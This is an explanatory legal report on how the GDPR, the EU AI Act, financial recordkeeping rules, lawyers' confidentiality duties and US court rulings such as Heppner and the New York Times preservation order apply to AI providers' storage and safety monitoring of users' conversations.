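HIPAA sets no maximum storage period for an AI provider, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so a provider could lawfully keep conversations for 30 days, or even two years, if it could show why it needed them that long. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which seems to conflict with the GDPR's limit.

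Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. When a doctor in Lyon asks a model to summarise a note, the prompt contains data about the patient, the doctor, and any relative the note mentions. Processing means any operation on such data, including storage and automated scanning, so a provider that promises no human review still processes everything in its log.

National regulators agree on common interpretations of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its 2025 and 2026 guidance covers related subjects such as online platforms, web scraping and anonymisation, so applying it to an AI provider's safety log requires some inference.

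### When the provider becomes a controller

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A hospital is the controller for its patients' notes, and Anthropic is its processor when the hospital uses Anthropic's API. A company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract says. Under Article 28, a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use.

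A provider can argue that it is still acting as a processor when it monitors for safety, because the hospital accepted the monitoring in its contract and the GDPR requires processors to keep data secure. But the provider decides what counts as misuse, how long to keep the text and when to close an account. If the hospital can't turn the monitoring off, the monitoring is hard to describe as the hospital's instruction. The provider's role probably differs from one use of the logs to the next.

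| What the provider does with the hospital's text | Likely role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a note | Processor | The hospital chose the purpose |
| Looks for thieves using the hospital's key | Arguably processor | The monitoring protects the hospital's own account |
| Compares the hospital's conversations with other customers' | Controller | The provider chose the purpose, and the benefit goes mostly to others |
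| Keeps a flagged conversation for two years | Controller | The provider chose the reason and the period |
| Trains a safety classifier on the text | Controller | The provider is improving its own product |

A provider that is a controller needs its own legal basis and is accountable to the people whose data is in the log. The hospital also needs a legal basis for giving patients' data to another controller, which is harder to justify than hiring a processor. Finding a basis is harder for public hospitals, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests, the most flexible basis, for their official tasks.

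A regulator could also treat the hospital and the provider as joint controllers. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) leave the choice between controller, joint controller and processor to case-by-case analysis.

### Purpose, amount and time

The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The hospital wrote the note to treat a patient, so searching it for signs of hacking is a new purpose. Whether that purpose is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the patient and what safeguards protect her. Watching for theft of the hospital's key is fairly close to the original purpose, but checking whether a competitor is copying the model is unrelated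 to her care.

"Safety" is also a vague purpose. Anthropic promises to use the logs of its most capable models only for safety, but a regulator would probably want it to list the harms it monitors for, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and child abuse, and to say whether it also trains classifiers on the logs.

Data minimisation limits how much data a company collects, however long it stores it. In the web scraping draft, the EDPB suggests precise collection criteria, filters that exclude some categories of data, and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) after collection. An AI provider could adapt all of these to its logs, for example by leaving out workspaces that handle clinical notes, removing names before writing the log, or keeping the full text only of conversations that already look suspicious.

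The storage limitation principle requires the provider to justify keeping logs for 30 days rather than a shorter period. A hospital that sends 2,000 notes a day has about 60,000 in a 30-day log and 14,000 in a seven-day log. In the earlier example of an attacker who sends requests steadily, a week of flags caught 94% of campaigns and a month of flags caught over 99%. If stored text followed the same pattern, the provider would have to justify holding 46,000 more of this hospital's notes to catch about one more campaign in 20. It might be able to do so if the extra campaigns were attacks on other hospitals, but it would need real detection figures, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published any.

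The two-year limit on flagged conversations is harder to defend. Once a reviewer decides that a flag was a false alarm, the provider no longer has a reason to keep the conversation and should delete it at once. Most flags are false alarms, though, and a provider without the staff to review them would keep harmless conversations for two years.

### The legitimate-interests test

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is impractical for a safety log, because a patient whose data appears in it has no dealings with the AI provider. The contract basis fails for the same reason, since it covers only contracts with the person whose data the company uses. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American duty to report child abuse material would not qualify. Most private companies would therefore turn to legitimate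 interests.

The EDPB describes the test as three cumulative conditions, so processing that fails any one of them is unlawful. Suppose an engineering firm's staff use a model to write software, and the provider wants to keep their conversations for 30 days.

The provider must first be pursuing a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's. This is easy to show, because the GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention and network security as examples, and the interests of potential crime victims also count.

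Next, the provider must need the data for that interest, so it has to explain why a less intrusive method would not work about as well. That is harder to do because Isak and Dressman's yes/no marks caught about as many simulated attacks as stored messages did, and OpenAI sells frontier models with zero data retention (ZDR). The provider's best reply is still that it can't run a new classifier on text it has deleted.

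Finally, the provider has to balance its interest against the rights of the people in the log. Their reasonable expectations matter a great deal, and an engineer whose employer has told her about the monitoring would hardly be surprised by it. Safeguards count too, so automated searches with rare, recorded human access should be easier to justify than a log that any employee can browse. The provider also has to consider possible harm, such as a wrongly closed account or a mistaken report to the police.

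A short log of ordinary business conversations could plausibly pass the GDPR's legitimate interests test. The case weakens as the text becomes more sensitive and the storage period longer. Anyone whose data is in the log can object to its use, and the provider must then stop using that person's data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

The EDPB's guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, offer some support by accepting that legitimate interests may justify a company's voluntary investigations to detect illegal content. The EDPB (2026) reported that respondents to its public consultation welcomed this point, though more than half of the 33 contributions came from companies and business associations. Charities and campaign groups asked for clear limits on surveillance technologies. The analogy with AI logs is imperfect,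 because platform users usually post for other people to see, while a firm's prompts are private.

### Health data and other special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company that keeps health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of these exceptions. Legitimate interest is a possible basis under Article 6 but not an exception under Article 9, so a provider could pass the legitimate-interests test and still be breaking the law. The table applies the most relevant exceptions to a log of clinical conversations.

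| Exception in Article 9 | Would it cover a safety log? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only if each patient agreed and could refuse without losing care |
| Health care | It covers summarising the note for treatment, but looking for hackers is not treatment |
| Vital interests | Only in emergencies where the patient can't consent |
| Substantial public interest | Only if an EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards |
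| Public health | Only if an EU or national law provides for it; a law on biological threats might |
| Legal claims | Perhaps for one disputed conversation, but not for the whole log |

A provider acting as a controller therefore has no obvious exception that would let it keep a log of clinical conversations. If its monitoring qualifies as a processor's work, it can rely on the hospital's exception, which covers managing health care as well as treatment and might also cover protecting the hospital's systems. That exception would be hard to apply to comparing patients' notes with unrelated users' conversations.

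The problem also arises outside hospitals, because ordinary users tell chatbots about their illnesses. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Read literally, this would make almost any general log of conversations unlawful unless an exception applied. Regulators seem unlikely to go that far, but the ruling gives providers a strong reason to filter out health data before they write the log.

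The AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but it has no similar exception for detecting misuse. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted lawmakers to keep the bias exception limited to strictly necessary processing, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* (2026).

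Article 10 of the GDPR also allows a company to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where the law authorises it. It is unclear whether a classifier's suspicion counts as such data, but a file of named users whom a reviewer has judged to be committing fraud is much more likely to.

### Notices, erasure and impact assessments

A controller has to tell people that it holds their data. If it did not get the data directly from them, it may skip individual notices that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider could rely on this exception for the thousands of patients in its log, whose addresses it usually doesn't have, but it should still publish the information. The hospital has to tell its own patients who receives their data.

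Patients can also ask for erasure. The GDPR requires an answer without undue delay and normally within one month, so a provider that keeps logs for 30 days will usually have deleted the conversation before the deadline. Erasure matters much more for a flagged conversation that the provider keeps for two years. The provider could then refuse only for a reason that the GDPR recognises, such as a legal duty to keep the text or a need for it in a legal claim.

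Finding the conversation to delete may be difficult, because a provider that encrypts its logs and bars staff from reading them can't simply search for a patient's name. A hospital that records the identifier of every request that used a patient's note could at least tell the provider which requests to delete.

Before a company starts processing that is likely to be high-risk, including large-scale use of health data, it has to complete a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on September 17, the EDPB considers an assessment likely to be mandatory for very large platforms that identify systemic risks. A hospital sending notes to an AI provider would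 usually need one as well. The hospital would struggle to explain why the processing is necessary, because only the provider knows how much misuse its log helps to catch, so it could reasonably ask for that figure before signing a contract.

### Transfers and OpenAI's European region

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company can transfer data if the European Commission has recognised the other country's protection as adequate, or if it uses a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. Letting a reviewer in California open a log stored in Frankfurt is also a transfer.

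OpenAI offers a European region, covering the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where it stores customer content and runs the model. In this region, it charges 10% more for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. To use the region, a customer must sign a contract amendment and get approval for one of four arrangements: ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and OpenAI's two substitutes for them. OpenAI does not require this of customers who choose its US region.

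Customers can't combine European storage with OpenAI's ordinary 30-day log, most likely because OpenAI stores those logs, or has them reviewed, outside Europe. So a small clinic in Spain that can't get approval for special terms can't get European storage either, even if it would accept the ordinary log.

The European region protects data less than its name suggests. Under Safety Retention, one of the four arrangements, OpenAI's staff can read conversations that its classifiers flag. The regional promise also covers only customer content. OpenAI may store "system data", which includes metadata without customer content, anywhere. OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata derived from customer content, so a high self-harm score linked to a user may well leave Europe even though the conversation stays there. If OpenAI or the hospital can connect that score to a person, the score is also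 health data.

In the UK region, OpenAI stores content locally but doesn't promise to run the model there, so a British hospital's notes may briefly leave the country for processing.

### What EDPS v SRB changes for encrypted logs

The GDPR might not apply to data that a provider holds but can't link to anyone. The Court of Justice ruled on a version of this question on September 4, 2025. The case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. In 2017 the SRB placed Banco Popular under resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency, and later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultants Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB had broken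 its duty to inform them.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, so no further analysis is needed to establish that it relates to that person. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on the position of the original controller when it collects the data, so the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

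The ruling concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR. It may help a provider argue that a stored log isn't personal data in its hands while only the customer has the key to decrypt it. But the provider processes personal data when it reads the conversation to answer it, and does so again if its monitoring system later decrypts the log, even if no employee reads it.

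A provider that acts as a processor has an even weaker argument that the notes are anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until October 30, data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. But digidata's blog post *Anonymisation After SRB* explains that data held by a processor are judged from the controller's perspective. Since the hospital can identify its patients, its processor would also have to treat the notes as personal data. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* called the EDPB's position striking because the SRB had itself shared the data with a processor, a fact the Court could not take into account.

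The EDPB (2026) reported in February that many participants at an event on anonymisation asked whether a controller still needs a processing contract with a recipient that can't identify anyone. A hospital would be wise to sign one even if the final guidelines don't require it, since it costs little.

Safety signals, the limited alerts that a provider receives without the conversation itself, are more likely to fall outside the GDPR. Suppose a provider receives only "cybersecurity, high severity, organisation 417". If organisation 417 is a hospital with 3,000 doctors, the provider probably can't tell whom the alert concerns, but if it is a practice with one doctor, the alert identifies her. An alert that includes a code for each user falls in between, because the hospital can match the code to a name, but the provider can do so only if it has some other way to identify the user. Under the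 SRB ruling, the hospital should tell its doctors about the alerts even if the provider can't identify them.

According to Inside Privacy, the EDPB also considers in the draft guidelines that anonymising data for a new purpose itself needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. A provider would need both to strip the identifiers from patients' notes and train a classifier on the anonymous text. De-identified notes are therefore easier to reuse under HIPAA than under the GDPR.

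### The proposed digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes to the EU's digital laws. The AI Act package has passed, but the data protection package, often called the digital omnibus or data omnibus, has not, so the current GDPR still applies.

The Commission wanted to write a broad version of the SRB ruling into the definition of personal data. Under its text, quoted in the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that "cannot identify the natural person to whom the information relates" by means it is reasonably likely to use, and would not become so merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this went beyond the ruling and narrowed the GDPR. The change would have strengthened the position of any AI provider that holds encrypted logs or coded alerts.

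White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on October 21, 2026 and kept the existing definition. The Council would add standards for pseudonymisation instead. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that the Council would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

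The Council's text would also let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. This might help a provider train a misuse classifier on health text, but searching a log for misuse is a different activity. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate. A hospital signing a contract now shouldn't count on the definition changing.

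### The AI Act's six-month logs

The AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that decides who gets credit, ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency, and AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. A tool that only summarises notes for a doctor would often fall outside the category, depending on how it is used.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace how a system worked, spot risks and monitor it after release. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

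Regulation 2026/1744 of July 8 postponed the AI Act's logging duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives delays in writing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

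The EU AI Act requires logs of events but does not generally require anyone to keep the text of prompts. It requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and then only the data that led to a match.

If a hospital buys triage software that runs on Claude, the software company is normally the provider of the high-risk system and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital's own staff build the tool, the hospital has both roles. Anthropic supplies a component and must give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The six-month log-retention duty would apply to Anthropic only if Anthropic itself sold the triage system.

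### The most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that almost certainly includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. For models released before that date, they have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the use of their models, and track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act does not require them to store conversations and sets no period for storing them.

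A provider that wants to keep logs could still use these duties to argue that the Act legally obliges it to process the data, because it can't reduce the risks of misuse without monitoring. A legal obligation is a stronger basis than legitimate interests because people have no right to object to the processing. The DSA guidelines offer a precedent, since the EDPB accepts in them that a platform's duty to protect minors can serve as a legal basis if the processing is necessary and proportionate and the platform can prove this. The board also told platforms not to store a user's age permanently based on that duty alone.

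An AI provider relying on the AI Act would have to supply the same proof, and OpenAI's offer of zero data retention (ZDR) would again weaken the provider's case. The argument is even weaker for health data, because the exception for substantial public interest requires a law with specific safeguards for the people concerned, and a general duty to reduce risk doesn't include any.

### Whether the duties conflict

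The table sets out who owes what.

| Who | Duty | Does it require stored conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as a triage software company | Keep event logs under its control for at least six months | Not generally |
| Deployer, such as the hospital | Keep event logs under its control for at least six months | Not generally |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Reduce risks from use; document and report serious incidents | No, though it may argue that it needs them |
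| Controller of personal data | Keep personal data no longer than necessary | No; it must justify any that it keeps |

These duties are mostly compatible. The hospital can run its triage tool under ZDR and keep the event log itself, recording the time, the model version, the patient's record number, the result and the name of the nurse who confirmed it. The AI provider then controls no log that it would have to keep. The six-month rule also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR allows a company to keep data that EU law requires it to keep, even if a patient asks for erasure. An abuse monitoring log would not meet the six-month duty, because the provider normally deletes it after 30 days.

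If the triage tool sends a heart attack patient to the back of the queue, investigators will want to know what text the model received, which a log of times and results won't show. Storing every prompt for six months would solve this but would also create a second collection of patient notes. The hospital could instead record which version of the patient's file the software sent, since it has to keep that file for medical reasons.

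The EDPB (2026) said in its annual report that it would publish joint guidelines with the Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected a first draft soon and a final version perhaps by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026), but the guidelines had apparently not appeared by early December. Until they do, a provider that cites the AI Act as its reason for keeping conversations is relying on its own reading of the law.

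## Finance and law: required records, confidentiality and court orders

The GDPR requires companies to justify how long they keep personal data, but financial regulators penalize firms that fail to keep business conversations. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion because their employees had discussed business in private messages that the firms did not save. A bank therefore has to store some of its AI conversations itself, regardless of its agreement with the AI provider.

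### Which AI conversations a financial firm must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 is the main US recordkeeping rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Broker-dealers must keep communications relating to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and their ledgers and daily records of trades for six years. They must either store these records so that nobody can alter or erase them, or keep a full audit trail of changes. Under Rule 204-2, investment advisers must keep a narrower set of written communications, those about recommendations, advice, orders and movements of clients' money, for five years.

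The EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to record telephone calls and electronic communications about client orders, including those meant to lead to a trade that never happened. Firms must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give clients a copy on request.

These rules apply to a conversation based on its subject and the people involved, regardless of the software used. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The table applies the rules to some typical uses.

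| Use of the model | Required record? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on a broker's website answers a customer's question about a fund | Yes | The broker is communicating with a customer |
| A client gives an order to an EU investment firm's AI agent | Yes | MiFID II covers electronic communications about orders |
| A model summarises a meeting about a trade, and a broker circulates the summary | Probably | It is an internal communication about the firm's business |
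| An adviser has a model draft a recommendation, then emails it to the client | The email, yes; the prompt and unsent drafts, unclear | The rule covers what the adviser sends and receives |
| An engineer has a model repair the staff canteen's web page | Probably not | It involves no customer, order or advice |

The fourth row matters most, because much office use of AI consists of prompts and drafts. A strict examiner could treat a prompt as a communication sent to an outside company. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report suggested that firms store prompt and output logs for accountability, so a cautious broker would keep both.

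An AI provider's abuse monitoring log can't serve as a bank's archive of required records. Providers usually keep the log for 30 days, while the shortest retention period in the SEC's rules is three years, and the bank usually can't search the log. An outside company that holds a broker-dealer's required records must also give the SEC a written undertaking about access to them.

Suppose a broker's staff have 10,000 conversations a day that count as records. After three years, the broker's archive holds about 11 million conversations. The provider's 30-day log holds 300,000, less than 3% as many, and the broker already has a copy of each. The broker therefore probably objects to the provider's log for some reason other than storage itself.

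### Rules on outside companies that hold customer data

US financial firms have to protect customer information under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Bank regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for lenders that are not banks, require firms to choose vendors that can protect the data, bind them by contract and monitor them. The FTC's Safeguards Rule also requires these lenders to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legitimate business need or a legal duty to keep it. Because Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for two years, a lender that sent a former customer's file to Claude could pass its own deadline while Anthropic still held the text.

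Separate disposal rules cover information taken from credit reports. They require a business to destroy the information so that nobody can reconstruct it, but they set no deadline. If a loan officer pastes a credit report into a prompt and the provider stores it, the rules apply to the provider's copy as well as the lender's.

The SEC's Regulation S-P covers brokers, advisers and investment funds. Under amendments adopted in 2024, a firm generally has 30 days to tell customers about a breach of sensitive information, and it must make sure its vendors report breaches to it within 72 hours. A vendor here is any company that receives, maintains, processes or has access to customer information in serving the firm. As under HIPAA, zero data retention (ZDR) does not exempt an AI provider from the rule.

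Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Each contract must state where the supplier processes and stores data, and guarantee that the firm can get its data back if the supplier fails or the contract ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm and its regulators must also have the right to inspect the supplier. An EU bank that let a supplier keep a month of prompts for such a function would need to be able to inspect the log.

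None of these rules forbids a vendor to store customer data. But each outside copy adds work, and a copy that people outside the bank may read creates another problem for investment banks. US law requires broker-dealers to have procedures against the misuse of important information that is not yet public, such as a planned merger. EU law requires companies and their advisers to list everyone working for them who has access to inside information. If a reviewer at an AI provider opened a flagged conversation about a merger, the reviewer would arguably belong on the bank's list, and the bank might not know who the reviewer was.

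### What the largest US banks asked for

The best evidence of what banks object to comes from Anthropic's consultation on its 30-day rule. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on it for months. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the centre's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had settled who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

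All four assume that the logs exist and that somebody monitors them. The customers Anthropic consulted already monitored their own staff for signs of insider misconduct and wanted help extending this to AI agents. They wanted to store the logs in their existing cloud accounts, under their own keys, access policies and audit logging, and have their own trained staff review the flags. They also worried about whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulatory standards. An endorsement apparently from Wells Fargo describes the arrangement the bank wanted, with logs "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys" while Anthropic operates the detection.

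Pogorelec concluded that customers had objected only to who did the reviewing. The record-keeping rules make this convincing, since a bank that must archive its communications for years has little reason to demand that nobody keep them. But Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and they came from companies willing to help design a monitoring system. A bank that wanted no monitoring would have had less reason to take part.

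Custody of the logs would not resolve companies' separate fears about trade secrets. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that banks and other companies fear the proprietary knowledge they share with model developers could help train future competitors. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* described similar distrust among companies whose data the developers want for specialised models.

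### A lawyer's duty of confidentiality

Lawyers have fewer rules on the form of their records but a much broader duty of secrecy. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, which most US states have adopted in some version, forbids lawyers to reveal information relating to a client's case, whatever its source, without the client's informed consent, with limited exceptions. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is and how much further protection would cost.

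The ABA applied this duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer must assess who else might see client information, inside and outside the firm, before entering it into an AI tool. The lawyer should read the provider's terms and privacy policy or consult somebody who has. If the tool learns from what users enter, its later answers could reveal one client's secrets to another user, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. The lawyer has to explain the particular risk to get that consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

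The strictest part of the opinion therefore concerns training. It does not apply to the business products of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have committed not to train on data from them. A 30-day log falls under the general test of reasonable efforts, as does a law firm's cloud storage, which lawyers have used for years. Human review is harder to dismiss. If a firm defending a man accused of hacking asks a model to explain the code police found on his laptop, a classifier could easily flag the conversation, and a reviewer outside the firm might then read what the man told his lawyer.

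Later guidance covers particular products. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, for example, addresses tools that record, transcribe and summarise calls with clients. These tools create records of calls that might once have left only a page of notes, so a firm has to consider what both it and the tool's supplier keep.

Confidentiality is different from attorney-client privilege. Confidentiality is a professional duty, and a lawyer who breaks it may face discipline. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client withhold communications with a lawyer from a court or an opponent. It covers only communications made in confidence to get or give legal advice. For example, a witness's address that a lawyer finds in a public directory can be confidential but is not privileged.

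The related work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider usually ends the privilege, but work product generally loses protection only if the opponent obtains it or becomes likely to obtain it. Storage by an AI provider therefore threatens privilege more than work product.

### Whether conversations with an AI system are privileged

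The leading US ruling arose from the prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a former executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner knew he was a target of the investigation when he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later arrested him, searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged.

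In February, Rakoff (2026) rejected the privilege claim in *United States v. Heppner*. Privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were also not confidential, because the privacy policy Heppner had accepted let Anthropic collect inputs and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The judge also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, but called this a closer question. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

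The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude and that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them.

Agents found the documents in Heppner's home, so the government would have had them even if Anthropic had deleted its own copy at once. Anthropic's terms still mattered, because its right to keep, use and disclose the text undermined his claim to have written it in confidence. Rakoff also relied on a January ruling in the copyright case against OpenAI, which had noted that the company keeps users' conversations in the normal course of business. A provider's ordinary storage practice can therefore weaken a user's legal claim to privacy.

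Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes some commentators' reading that using AI always waives privilege, pointing out that the judge applied traditional principles that do not depend on the technology. The judge wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as the lawyers' agent. Courts have long extended privilege to such agents, for example an accountant who explains a client's books to the lawyer. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the court also left open whether a lawyer's own use would be protected and whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

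In another February ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in the Eastern District of Michigan, the court instead protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents that a party or the party's representative prepares for a lawsuit, while Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting mainly lawyers' thinking. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* read the two decisions together as protecting, at most, people without lawyers, and treated them as a warning to advise clients about using AI.

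| Who uses the AI tool | Position after the February 2026 rulings |
|---|---|
| A client with a lawyer, on his own initiative, on a public service | Neither privileged nor work product, according to Rakoff |
| A client, on the lawyer's instructions | Open, though Rakoff suggested that privilege might apply |
| A lawyer, with a business product that does not train on the text | Open, though courts' treatment of other helpers favours protection |
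| A person representing herself in a civil case | Work product, according to the Michigan court |

With ZDR, a law firm in the third row could better argue that it kept the conversation confidential, but it would still have to show the other elements of privilege, such as a purpose of legal advice. The two district court decisions don't bind other courts, so a firm can't yet treat any provider's terms as a guarantee.

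Courts also impose confidentiality directly. In lawsuits between companies, a judge often issues a protective order limiting who may see each side's secret documents, and some of these orders now have clauses on AI. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, the order required written certification of deletion, access and security safeguards before anyone submitted confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, gave a desktop version of OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the judge ruled on December 2, 2026 that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. A lawyer under such an order has to know what the provider deletes and when. The certification is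 harder to give if the provider keeps logs for 30 days, and harder still if it may keep flagged text for two years.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, claiming that they used its articles without permission to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations later joined. The news organisations wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they raised with the court OpenAI's deletion of some conversations. At first the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all conversations and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws supported those requests.

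On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, after receiving no assurance that the company would keep the data voluntarily. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. The court declined to reconsider a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

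OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out which customers the order affected.

| Product | Affected? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without a ZDR agreement | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with ZDR | No |

The written order does not mention exclusions for ChatGPT Enterprise or zero data retention (ZDR) customers. OpenAI says the court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. For ZDR customers, the company says it had nothing to preserve because it had never stored their prompts and answers. These customers included hospitals that used the API under OpenAI's business associate agreement, which then required ZDR.

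The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement the court approved on October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI could stop preserving the data it had already set aside from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but had to keep the rest of that data. It also had to go on preserving output data from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

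Suppose a small law firm in Chicago used ChatGPT Team and deleted a conversation about a client on June 1, 2025. The firm would have expected OpenAI to erase it by early July, but OpenAI had to keep it even after the court order ended, and the agreement set no date for deleting it. If a Paris firm had deleted a conversation on the same day, OpenAI would have kept it for only a few months. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data and that it would use the data only to meet legal obligations.

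### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations that OpenAI still had. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It compresses older logs and moves them offline, where it can search only limited metadata such as the date. Finding every chat that mentions the Times would require decompressing billions of conversations, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. OpenAI (2025) reported that the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million.

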